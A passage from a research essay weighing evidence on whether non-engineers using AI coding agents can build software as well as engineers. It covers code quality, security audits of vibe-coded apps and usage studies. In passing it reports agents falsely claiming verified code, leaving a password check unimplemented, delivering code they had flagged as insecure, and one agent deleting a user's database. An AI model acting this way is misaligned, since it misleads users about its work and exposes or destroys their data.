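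The studies also covered different tools. Autocomplete offers a few lines at a time, which a junior programmer can often judge immediately. The Science study covers AI-written code of any origin, including whole functions from chatbots. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers understand such code and find its mistakes faster. In Murphy-Hill and colleagues' survey, one Microsoft engineer similarly doubted that juniors who "don't know what they don't know" could use agents as effectively.

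The work differed too. A junior at Microsoft probably gets well-defined tasks and has a senior colleague to review the result, while a newcomer to open source may have neither. METR's 16 developers, by contrast, were experts working on programs they knew thoroughly, and AI slowed them down most where they knew the program best. An expert can also be new to a program, so years of experience may matter less than how well someone knows the program.

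Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests and judged seniority by job title. Daniotti and colleagues counted commits and judged seniority by years active on GitHub. Demirer and colleagues sorted developers by how much they had been producing, so their least active group may include experts who write little public code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no steady trend with seniority at Microsoft in 2026. The newest and longest-serving engineers gained more than those in between, though some of the newest were probably still learning the job.

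These differences would change the gap between senior and junior programmers only moderately. Suppose a senior engineer completes ten tasks a week and a junior six. With the gains Cui and colleagues found, the senior would complete 10.7 and the junior 8.4, so the gap would shrink from 4 tasks to 2.3. If the senior gained 6.2% and the junior nothing, as in the Science study, the gap would grow to 4.6. Both sets of figures describe tools from before 2025, and even the juniors in these studies could read the code AI gave them.

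## What makes software good, and how AI-written code measures up

People who can't read code have to judge a program by using it. They can learn part of what they need to know that way, but premise B2 is that AI-written code has all the qualities of professional work, including those a user can't see.

### Five qualities, most of them hidden

Good software does what people asked for, handles unusual cases, resists attack, is easy to change and runs dependably. The hospital administrator can check the first by comparing her scheduler's rota with the one she wanted. She finds out how the software handles unusual cases only when one comes up, such as the night when the clocks go back and the shift lasts an extra hour.

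The other three can stay hidden for longer. If an outsider copies the nurses' home addresses, her screen looks the same. She learns that the program is hard to change only when she asks for a new feature and the agent breaks an old one. A program that works for five nurses in a trial may fail when 300 open it on the morning the new rota appears.

The hidden qualities matter more in some programs than in others. Suppose an accountant has a script that renames her invoices, a personnel manager has a web dashboard of staff absences, and a shop has a system that takes card payments.

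| Quality | Invoice script | Absence dashboard | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what was asked | She looks at the renamed files | He compares totals with the records | Every amount must be right |
| Handles unusual cases | She fixes the odd file by hand | Two employees may share a name | A customer who clicks twice must pay once |
| Resists attack | Runs only on her computer | Must hide medical details from other staff | Criminals will try to break in |
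| Is easy to change | An agent can rewrite it from scratch | His successor will need to update it | Many people will change it for years |
| Runs dependably | Once a month, while she watches | During office hours | Day and night |

The accountant can make a script as good as an engineer's in every respect that matters to her. An engineer's code might be tidier, but she wouldn't benefit from that. The manager can get the charts right and still publish his colleagues' medical records. A successful test purchase is almost no evidence of the payment system's quality. The same person using the same agent could therefore match an engineer's quality on the script but not on the payment system.

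### Code that passes its tests

Engineers write automatic tests for some of the hidden qualities, but a test covers only what someone thought to test. In March, METR (2026) measured how much these tests miss. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of repairs to real programs. They also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR compared the models with that figure rather than with 100%.

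Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was merely wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke unrelated parts of the program or failed to fix the reported bug.

These results probably understate what agents can do now. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. OpenAI also points out that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict on AI-written code, because they were written to check one particular solution. That seems to have had little effect on these results, since the maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of the 27 tasks they checked for this.

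A maintainer's approval doesn't prove quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents had written to make a program faster. Only 18 clearly did so, while 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the change worked. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) looked at refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Maintainers merged 73.5% of the agents' changes, including some that set off new security warnings that nobody visibly discussed.

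Repairs made after a merge are better evidence. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged changes in popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025 to see which later needed repair. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' changes needed a repair, compared with 2.34% of the human ones. Within the same project, the odds of repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% interval 1.10–2.39).

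The gap is real but small, about one extra repair for every 75 changes, and it leaves out faults that nobody had noticed after a month. The agent that made the original change also submitted 69.6% of the repairs to agents' work, which gives some support to Masad's view that AI can fix the problems it creates. But these projects had at least 500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, so many people were using the software and reporting what went wrong. The administrator's scheduler has only its nurses to use it and report faults.

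### Whether AI-written code is harder to change

Researchers usually judge how easy code is to change by how it looks. They count "code smells", patterns such as very long functions or repeated passages that work but tend to cause trouble later. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks on 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 projects and found 484,366 problems, 89.3% of them code smells. Nearly a quarter of the problems they tracked were still in the latest version of the project. At least 85% of each AI tool's commits added no problems, and the researchers didn't count problems in human commits for comparison.

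A direct test is to ask somebody else to change the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) did this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a recipe website written in Java, about half of them with AI. In the second, 75 new people each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

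| Result of the second phase | Building on AI-assisted code | Building on unassisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code quality score (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The time difference has a 95% interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. But given these results, AI assistance is unlikely to have made the code far harder for the next person to work with.

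The trial took place in late 2024, before most developers used agents, and nearly all the people using AI were professionals who could correct it. One, with 30 years of experience, said the AI sometimes gave "hacky answers" and that this experience had been important for spotting them. So Borg and colleagues show that engineers can use AI without making their code harder to change, but not what happens when nobody involved can recognise a bad answer.

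Two newer experiments had agents write code alone and other agents change it later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted some functions from real programs and had an agent rewrite them until they passed the original tests. They then gave an agent the same follow-up task on the human version and on the rewritten one. Across 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), agents did worse on agent-written code in 12, by up to 13.1 percentage points, and better in 3. The usual measures of tidy code didn't explain the difference. The best clues were small changes in how the rewritten functions checked their input and handled errors.

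In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own earlier work than when they built on the developers'. Earlier mistakes caused most of the gap. Two thirds of the programs that agents had already changed were failing tests from an earlier task, and the next agent inherited the fault with no warning of it. When the earlier work passed all its tests, the gap disappeared.

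Both experiments fit the view that agents' code is hard to build on mainly because it contains undetected faults, and less because it is messy. They seem to disagree because the rewritten functions in the first one caused trouble even though they had passed their tests, but tests often miss unusual cases such as mishandled input and errors. This is fairly good news for engineers, who can add tests and insist that they pass. It helps a non-engineer less, since she may not know which tests are missing.

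Changing a program also takes someone who understands it. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 students, researchers and professional developers do one programming task with AI and another without (*More Code, Less Understanding?*). With AI they completed more than twice as much of the task, but their median score on questions about their own code fell from 100% to 87.5%. That is a modest loss for people who can read the code and catch up later.

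### Security and exposed apps

The evidence against B2 is strongest on security. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on adding features to real programs, and more than 70% of their working solutions contained a flaw an attacker could exploit. The test was deliberately hard, since it used tasks where human programmers had originally introduced a flaw too. It shows that agents' working code is often insecure, but not that agents write less secure code than people.

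In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) found 9,041 finished applications on GitHub in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and audited 200 that were live on the web. They counted a flaw only if two security experts agreed that someone could exploit it. Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one such flaw, and the experts rated about two thirds of the 1,186 flaws as high or critical severity.

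Broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't, was the most common type of flaw and appeared in 64% of the applications. In one application, the agent left a note in the log-in code to add a password check later but never added it, so anyone could sign in by typing a registered email address. The owner wouldn't have noticed the missing check, because they could still sign in.

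Deng and colleagues did not compare the applications with human-written ones, and many small sites built by professionals also have security flaws. Their sample also includes hobby projects and probably some applications built by engineers. Still, a rate of 91% makes it hard to believe that AI-written code is secure unless someone interferes with it.

Some of the most public failures had little to do with code. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other files made with Lovable, Replit and two similar services, and that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made new apps public unless the user changed a setting. PPC Land, citing WIRED's report on the same research, says instead that more than 5,000 apps had practically no security and that close to 2,000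 of those seemed to expose private data.

On either count, roughly 1% or less of what Red Access found was a leak. Much of the rest may have been public on purpose, such as a restaurant's menu. But Red Access came across the apps while investigating employees' unauthorised use of AI, so the companies may not have known they had anything to protect. *Grok Build*, a page by the Swiss hosting firm Cyberdine Systems, reports a similar problem with another tool, where more than 35,000 apps were open without a log-in. It attributes this to the way the tool shared them.

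Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, combined several of these problems. Its founder said he hadn't written a line of its code. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, including 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. A visitor could have taken over any agent's account or rewritten any post. The site's visible quality was still good enough to attract those users.

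### Deciding what to build and writing it down

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, gave the best-known account of why software is hard to build. His 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* divides the difficulty into an essential part, working out exactly what the software should do in every situation, and an accidental part, expressing that in a form a computer can run. Better programming languages had already removed much of the accidental part, and Brooks argued that removing the rest could not make programmers ten times as productive unless the remainder took up more than nine tenths of their effort.

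Coding agents remove nearly all of it, leaving the essential part, where many of the flaws in vibe-coded software begin. Deng and colleagues traced 55.5% of these flaws to agents building what the user asked for when the request left out a security rule, such as checking on the server whether a user may see a record.

Yet AI can supply some of the missing rules. In a later experiment by the same researchers, telling the model that the code should be ready for production cut the rate of these flaws from 24.2% to 6.1%. The user didn't have to know the rules, because the model had already learned them and needed only a cue to apply them. AI therefore affects two parts of Brooks's essential difficulty differently. Every web application should store passwords safely, and a model can learn that from other people's programs. Domain expertise helps with the rules that only someone at the hospital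 knows, such as that a nurse returning from sick leave can't work nights, or that two particular wards share a pharmacist.

### What spreadsheets suggest

Non-engineers have been programming in spreadsheets for decades. Each formula is a small program, and most people who write formulas have no training in testing. Raymond Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, collected audits of spreadsheets used in real organisations and found errors in 88% of 113 files. Even careful people can produce error rates this high. If 1% of formulas are wrong, a spreadsheet with 200 of them has an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

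Such errors can last for years in important work. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper on government debt and growth. One of its spreadsheet formulas left five of 20 countries out of an average. No outsider noticed until 2013, when a graduate student obtained the spreadsheet. Reinhart and Rogoff were experts in the subject, but the wrong average looked as plausible as the right one.

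Panko argues that professional programmers make mistakes at similar rates but catch more of them, because they spend much of a project on testing and review. If he is right, non-engineers lack a routine for finding errors more than a talent for avoiding them. This part of the comparison applies well to AI-written software, which people also tend to trust once it seems to work.

Other parts don't carry over. The accountant can click on a cell and read its formula, but she can't read an agent's Python. A spreadsheet also usually stays among colleagues, while a web application may be open to the whole internet, so we can't learn much about security from the history of spreadsheets. But a coding agent can write tests and look for its own mistakes, which ordinary spreadsheet software never did. Companies also kept using spreadsheets despite the errors, because a flawed tool the same day was often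 better than a proper one months later. They will probably accept flaws in small AI-written programs for the same reason.

### How companies let non-engineers build

Companies that want the benefits without the leaks can use restricted platforms, automatic security checks and review by engineers. They often combine them.

A restricted platform takes dangerous decisions away from the person building the app. The company's engineers set up log-ins, storage and permissions once, and every app uses them. On Microsoft's Power Platform, for example, administrators decide which data sources an app may combine, so they can prevent one that reads personnel files from also posting to social media. Replit applied the same principle when it separated test and live databases after its agent deleted Lemkin's data. Making every new app private until someone deliberately publishes it would apply it too,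 and would have prevented many of the exposures Red Access found. However, people can build only what the platform allows, which is enough for an absence dashboard but not for a payment system.

Automatic checks look for flaws before an app goes live, or steer the agent away from making them. Deng and colleagues tested the second approach. They took 70 flaws from their sample, restored each program to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each set-up three times per flaw, making 210 runs per set-up.

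| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a short, plain request | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Request also asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Agent has an added set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request also says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

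Two of the cheapest measures more than halved the flaws, and a company can build both into its tools so that employees don't have to remember them. The last row shows a risk for non-engineers who copy technical language they don't understand. The researchers think the agent followed the detailed instructions too literally and used less judgement. No set-up removed every flaw, and in 21% of the runs that went wrong, the agent had identified the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. A check that can block publication is therefore safer than one that only prints a warning.

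Review by an engineer catches more but costs much more. The median application in the full collection had 8,254 lines of code. An engineer who reads 400 lines an hour would need almost 21 hours to read it, which costs about $3,100 at $150 an hour. If a company's non-engineers publish 20 such applications a month, reviewing them would take more than two and a half full-time engineers, and engineers are already short of time to review their colleagues' code. An engineer with an agent might build the dashboard in less than 21 hours, and then the company would save nothing by letting the manager build it.

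Review takes much less time if the engineer reads only the parts that control log-ins, permissions and stored data. At two hours per application, reviewing the same 20 takes 40 hours a month, a quarter of one engineer's time. A restricted platform makes this easier because those parts are the same in every app. It also makes sense to match the review to the risk. The accountant's script needs no review, the dashboard needs a short one, and engineers should be responsible for the payment system from the start.

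### Whether better models will make the rules unnecessary

Masad thinks a second agent can do the reviewing, and the security audit gives him some good evidence, because AI auditors found the flaws. They produced 11,150 raw reports, many of them duplicates, which the researchers and further agents reduced to 1,287 likely flaws. The human experts confirmed 92% of these. Two outside researchers examined 20 of the applications by hand and found nothing the AI had missed. The audits used about 14 million tokens per application, which would cost around $70 at $5 per million, a small fraction of the price of a full human review.

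Models also seem to be getting better at avoiding flaws. GPT-5.6 Terra repeated only about a quarter of the mistakes that earlier agents had made on the same tasks. Some of that improvement is luck, because identical runs often gave different results, so even the same agent wouldn't repeat all of its mistakes.

The comparison between models gives less support to the idea that progress alone will solve the problem. The middle model did much better than the weakest, but the strongest did no better than the middle one. With 210 runs for each, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points, so this doesn't prove that progress has stopped. But adding the words "ready for production" to the request made a bigger difference than using the stronger model, which suggests that the agents could already write safer code but didn't always do so.

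If that is right, the makers of coding tools could remove many of these flaws fairly soon by making security checks compulsory. A company could then drop most of its reviews of ordinary dashboards, though it would still need someone who knows what each dashboard should show and who should see it. For a payment system, it would need strong evidence that the checks rarely miss anything, and it would need engineers to gather that evidence.

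## How close non-engineers come to engineers

The hospital administrator can ask for code that is "ready for production" as easily as an engineer can. But Premise B3 also requires her to say what the scheduler should do, tell whether it does it, and recover when the agent gets stuck. Suppose she wants a rule that nurses returning from sick leave don't work nights. She has to state the rule clearly, notice if a new rota violates it, and recover if the agent's fix breaks the holiday calendar.

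Her knowledge of the wards helps her state the rule. It is less clear whether it also helps her notice and recover from faults, or whether that takes some knowledge of programming. Few researchers have directly compared non-engineers with engineers. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, 78% of the sources on the question addressed novices or non-programmers, but the reviewers could report no finding on how novices and experts differ.

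### What happened in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic has the most data, from an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, an AI model, rather than the researchers, read each transcript and inferred the user's occupation and expertise and whether the session succeeded.

The model inferred occupation from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary. It had instructions not to treat coding as evidence of a programming job, so a lawyer who built a script to find missing contract clauses would count as a lawyer. It inferred an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

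It rated expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. The rating applies to the task, not the person, so a senior engineer asking their first question about the Rust language counts as a beginner.

A session succeeds if the user achieves what they set out to do. Anthropic counts the success as verified if the transcript also contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation.

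| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Produced code, software occupations | 34% | 89% |
| Produced code, other occupations | 29% | 88% |
| All, novices at the task | 15% | 77% |
| All, intermediate to expert | 28–33% | 91–92% |
| Hit trouble, novices | 4% | 60% |
| Hit trouble, experts | 15% | about 80% |

In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Software and other occupations both improved over the seven months, and the five-point gap between them stayed the same.

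Expertise made a bigger difference than occupation. The expertise figures compare people in the same broad kind of job, in sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month and subject. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the task seems to be enough for most of the benefit. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice.

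These figures are the basis for Anthropic's view that domain expertise matters more than a coding background. If Anthropic is right, the administrator already has most of what she needs.

### Why the gap between occupations may be misleading

People chose their own tasks, so engineers and non-engineers could have similar success rates even if their abilities differ a lot. Suppose engineers succeed at 50% of easy tasks and 18% of hard ones, and do equal numbers of each, for an overall rate of 34%. Suppose non-engineers succeed at 35% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, but four fifths of their tasks are easy, for an overall rate of 29%. Those overall rates match what Anthropic found, but in this example engineers do better by 15 points on easy tasks and 13 points on hard ones.

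Success also means reaching one's own goal, so an accountant who gets her invoices renamed and an engineer who stops a payment system from charging customers twice each count as one success. Because the user's confirmation counts as hard evidence, if the administrator thanked Claude for a scheduler that exposes her nurses' addresses, that could count as a verified success. Anthropic notes a milder form of this problem, that managers may do well partly because they are more likely to say when they get what they asked for. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether anyone used the code afterwards.

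Some of the bias may instead favor engineers. They commit their code and run tests out of habit, which leaves hard evidence of success in the transcript. A non-engineer may produce an equally good program without leaving that evidence. This could explain why the gap shrinks to one point for partial success, although almost everyone meets that standard, so it can't separate the groups well.

The study left out automated runs and the use of Claude Code inside other companies' code editors, much of which is probably engineers' work. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it benefits if people in every profession believe they can use it. It disclosed these limits, but its figures are stronger evidence that non-engineers often get what they want from an agent than that they can do an engineer's work.

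### Domain expertise or coding knowledge

The expertise figures have a different weakness, because the model rated the user's expertise from the same transcript it used to judge success. The same user can look precise when Claude understands a request at once and needs no correction, and confused when a session goes badly. Expertise could lead to success, but success could also raise the expertise rating. Rating only the user's first message, written before Claude had done anything, would have avoided most of this problem.

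An "expert" may be a programmer who knows every file in a program, as well as an accountant who understands her reconciliation rules. Anthropic's example of an expert-level request shows deep knowledge of a program and its technical environment. Comparing people within the same kind of job only partly separates knowledge of the subject from knowledge of code, because some scientists and financial analysts write code every day.

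In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) gave 100 university students small finished applications, such as a meal planner, to copy or extend by instructing Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The students could see the application but not its code. They also took separate tests of computer science and general reasoning, and wrote an essay explaining a technical idea to a non-expert.

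Students' computer science scores had a correlation of 0.39 with the quality of the applications they built, and their essay scores had a correlation of 0.29. Roughly, if you picked two students at random, the one with the higher computer science score would have built the better applications about 63% of the time, and the one with the higher essay score about 59% of the time. When the researchers controlled for general reasoning, the correlations fell to 0.28 for computer science and 0.19 for writing, and the one for writing could be due to chance.

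Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that the students who knew more computer science did better because they were better at breaking a problem into parts, or had more exact words for what they wanted. They couldn't have gained an advantage by reading the code, since nobody could see it. Nor did their advantage come simply from more practice with AI, because students who used it more often did slightly worse.

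The experiment compared students with more and less computer science knowledge, but none were complete beginners, because all had taken an introductory course. Domain expertise also couldn't help them, because the researchers supplied the application to copy. The administrator has no finished scheduler to copy and has to know which rules the scheduler needs.

These results and Anthropic's are compatible if domain expertise determines whether the scheduler has the right rules and coding knowledge helps get the agent to follow them. Domain expertise plausibly matters more than coding knowledge for small programs, where agents now need little help, but neither study measured both in the same people.

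### Noticing what is wrong

A program can look as if it works when it doesn't. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) describe a shop that displays "Discount applied!" when a customer enters a code but never changes the total. They had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four applications, adding and changing features in stages, and found 23 different failures of this general kind.

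Users could spot some of these failures immediately, such as a gallery that opened the wrong picture. Others appeared only after a later change. In an application for scheduling speakers, all three systems limited each speaker to one slot, but dropped that rule when a later request allowed several speakers in a slot. The administrator could have the same problem if she asks for two nurses per shift and the agent drops the rule that one nurse can't be on two wards at once. She would recognise the mistake if she saw it, but she might not think to recheck a rule that worked last week.

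Automatic tests could recheck it for her, but someone has to supply the right answer. An agent that writes tests by reading its own program may record a fault as the correct behaviour. Her domain expertise is most useful here, if she has a way to express it. FlowCheck, a tool built by Vir and colleagues, lets users click on parts of an application and state what should happen, for example that pressing a button must change the total, and then checks the code. It found all 30 faults the researchers had planted in four applications, while the best AI model they asked to look for faults found 26. However, it could fully express only 11 of the 23 failures the researchers had found earlier.

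Most people have no such tool and check the program just by running it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), scientists described how they had checked code from AI. They ran it in 53% of the accounts, while 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Scientists are experts in their code's subject, so this is some evidence that domain expertise doesn't lead people to check code thoroughly.

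Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to make people check its code. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novice developers and 54 professionals who used AI to write software. All three groups were about equally aware that AI's code can look right and be wrong. But about 45% of the professionals said they always checked it before use, and the only people who said they never checked were non-developers.

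The difference seems to come more from practice than from job titles. People who coded more without AI checked more often. Once Fawzy and colleagues controlled for this and for experience with AI tools, the group people belonged to no longer predicted how often they checked. But nearly half of the non-developers never coded without AI, so they weren't getting that practice.

Professionals can be careless too. In the survey behind *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of respondents said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and about 99% had at some point accepted code with a subtle bug. More experienced respondents read more carefully, but the link was weak.

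Using AI may also make engineers worse at finding errors. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior engineers built two features with a Python library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. On a quiz straight afterwards, they scored 50% on average, while those who had coded by hand scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors.

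How the engineers used AI seemed to matter. Four who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to fix their errors averaged 24%. Two who let it write the code and then asked questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are far too small to prove anything, but Anthropic thinks people can keep more of their understanding if they ask for explanations. Non-engineers could also ask for explanations, though they would find it harder to tell whether the explanations were right.

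The trial is discouraging for non-engineers because the engineers who learned least were working much as a non-engineer has to. The administrator would start out knowing less than they did, and on this evidence she wouldn't learn much by watching an agent work. But the trial also suggests that engineers could get worse, which would narrow the gap between them and her.

That effect is probably modest for code an engineer has just produced. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write some code themselves and generate some with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves and finished the search 20% faster. The loss was clearest among those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little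 with the task, though even they could read code, unlike the administrator.

### When the agent gets stuck

Anthropic counted a session as troubled if the transcript showed an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The tasks in experts' troubled sessions were worth about twice as much as those in novices', so they were probably harder. The figures adjust for task value only in broad bands, so the real gap in ability to recover may be larger.

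Novices in this study aren't necessarily non-engineers, but the survey by Fawzy and colleagues shows a similar pattern when comparing occupations. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of debugging the code, and more likely to give up because they couldn't understand it.

Asking the AI again is often sensible, but users can get stuck doing it repeatedly. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a non-professional who pasted 31 error messages into the chat in a row. Agents have since become better at handling error messages on their own. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Non-engineers should benefit most, because they were the least able to fix the code themselves.

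Non-engineers still have to deal with agents that wrongly report success. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes a medium-sized application built with a Google tool. After every round of changes, the tool reported that it had verified the code, although faults remained. The researchers tested every feature, told the tool what was wrong and tested again until nothing failed. They argue that non-developers could do this too.

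*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a primary school teacher, not a programmer, who made an application for managing school trips while working entirely in Romanian. She wrote a specification, tested the result and had the AI correct its mistakes, some of them serious. Her case shows that patience and domain expertise can be enough to build an application when its faults are visible on the screen.

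One person's story can't show how often other people would succeed, and collections of such stories don't help much, because people who abandon a project are less likely to write about it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviewed 132 accounts of vibe coding, of which 64% described fast, easy success and 11% described a breakdown or an abandoned project.

### Earlier experiments with outsiders

Experiments can include the people who fail. The best-known experiment on technical work used GPT-4, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group 90-minute tasks that the firm would normally give to data scientists. Most of the consultants had no coding experience. Some received ChatGPT and training in how to use it, while others received training in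 how to use ordinary websites for programmers.

The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on the coding task, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction. They still did worse overall than data scientists who worked without AI. Those who already had some coding skill matched the data scientists on coding and statistics but not on prediction. Even a little coding knowledge seems to have helped, although these consultants may also have been better at technical work in general.

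Afterwards, the consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others on technical questions without it, and they were worse at guessing which problems it could solve. Only 487 of the 986 participants submitted work, so the scores leave out many who may have struggled.

How far people are from their own field may matter too. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested this at IG, a British trading company, where employees from different occupations planned and wrote articles for its website. Fortune (2026) reports that AI almost closed the gap between specialists and outsiders in planning, but couldn't fully close it in writing for those whose jobs were furthest from the specialists'. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told the workplace publication Charter that in a field people don't understand, "we are just performing at the baseline of the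 model".

People working on familiar problems have done better. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI developed product ideas as good as those from pairs without it. Neither experiment involved software, but together they suggest that AI is a better substitute for a colleague when the user knows the subject, as the administrator knows nurses' shifts.

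### The Stanford experiment

In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University ran the most direct test of non-engineers so far. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of a large Indian IT services firm to different levels of AI. Of these, 2,556 were non-coders from departments such as sales and marketing, who typically had no formal coding skill.

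Everyone worked for seven hours on 14 programming tasks, which added features to the firm's own document-management application. Its code had never been online, so the AI models couldn't have been trained on it. One group had GitHub Copilot with only Claude Haiku, a small model, and another could also use the stronger Sonnet and Opus. A third group, of only developers and technical leaders, had no AI. The researchers thought it would be unfair to make non-coders try the tasks without AI, so they set non-coders' score without AI to zero.

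For half the tasks, participants received a formal specification that stated every rule. For the other half, they received the transcript of an interview in which a non-technical person informally explained what they needed. Both contained all the necessary information. Hidden tests graded the code, and participants could submit as often as they liked, but learned only how many tests their code passed. The researchers also ran the models on every task without a person.

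No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The design allows all three comparisons of non-engineers with engineers:

| Comparison | Result in favour of non-engineers | Result against them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers without AI | Non-coders with AI score at least as high as developers without it | Developers without AI stay clearly ahead |
| Engineers with the same AI | Non-coders score close to developers, with both kinds of requirements | A clear gap that the stronger models don't narrow |
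| AI alone | Non-coders beat the models working alone | Non-coders only equal the models, or do worse |

The interview tasks will be especially useful for testing how well people can specify what is needed. If non-coders keep up with engineers on formal specifications but fall behind on interviews, then turning vague wishes into exact rules is part of an engineer's skill that AI hasn't replaced. If the gap is the same on both, it has another cause.

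Non-coders can gain more from AI than developers do and still not match them. Suppose AI raises non-coders' scores from 0 to 40% and developers' scores from 50% to 80%. The non-coders gain more, but developers still score twice as high.

The choice of tasks makes the test harder for non-coders. The researchers started with 20 tasks and removed any that the strongest model solved on its first attempt. Suppose developers score 60% on the remaining 14 tasks and non-coders score 30%. If the model could do all six dropped tasks for anyone, the scores over the full 20 would be 72% and 51%. A company whose work includes many easy tasks would see a smaller gap than the one in the experiment.

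In other respects the test is easier than real life. Non-coders learn after each submission whether anything is still wrong, which the administrator would have to discover herself. They also receive complete requirements that someone else thought of, so the experiment can't measure the advantage an accountant has when she builds her own accounting tool.

The hidden tests check some unusual cases, but like any tests they can miss security flaws and code that is hard to change. They also can't show whether anyone wants the program. Another trial, *Production with and by AI* (Conlon, 2026), may help with that, because its participants design a web game with a coding agent and sell it to other participants. It has no results yet.

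### Answers to the three comparisons

A non-engineer with a current agent can probably match an engineer who works without AI on small programs whose results are easy to check. Consultants with a little coding skill matched data scientists on some tasks when they used GPT-4, and agents now do much more of the work than GPT-4 did. The administrator could plausibly produce a useful scheduler sooner than an engineer coding by hand, especially if the engineer had to learn the hospital's rules first. She is much less likely to match an engineer on programs such as a payment system, where the qualities she can't see matter most.

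A non-engineer probably can't match an engineer who has the same agent, except on tasks so easy that the agent needs no help. The engineer is more likely to check the code and has more ways to recover when the agent fails. The five-point gap in Anthropic's sessions is the best evidence that the difference is small, but the two groups were doing different work.

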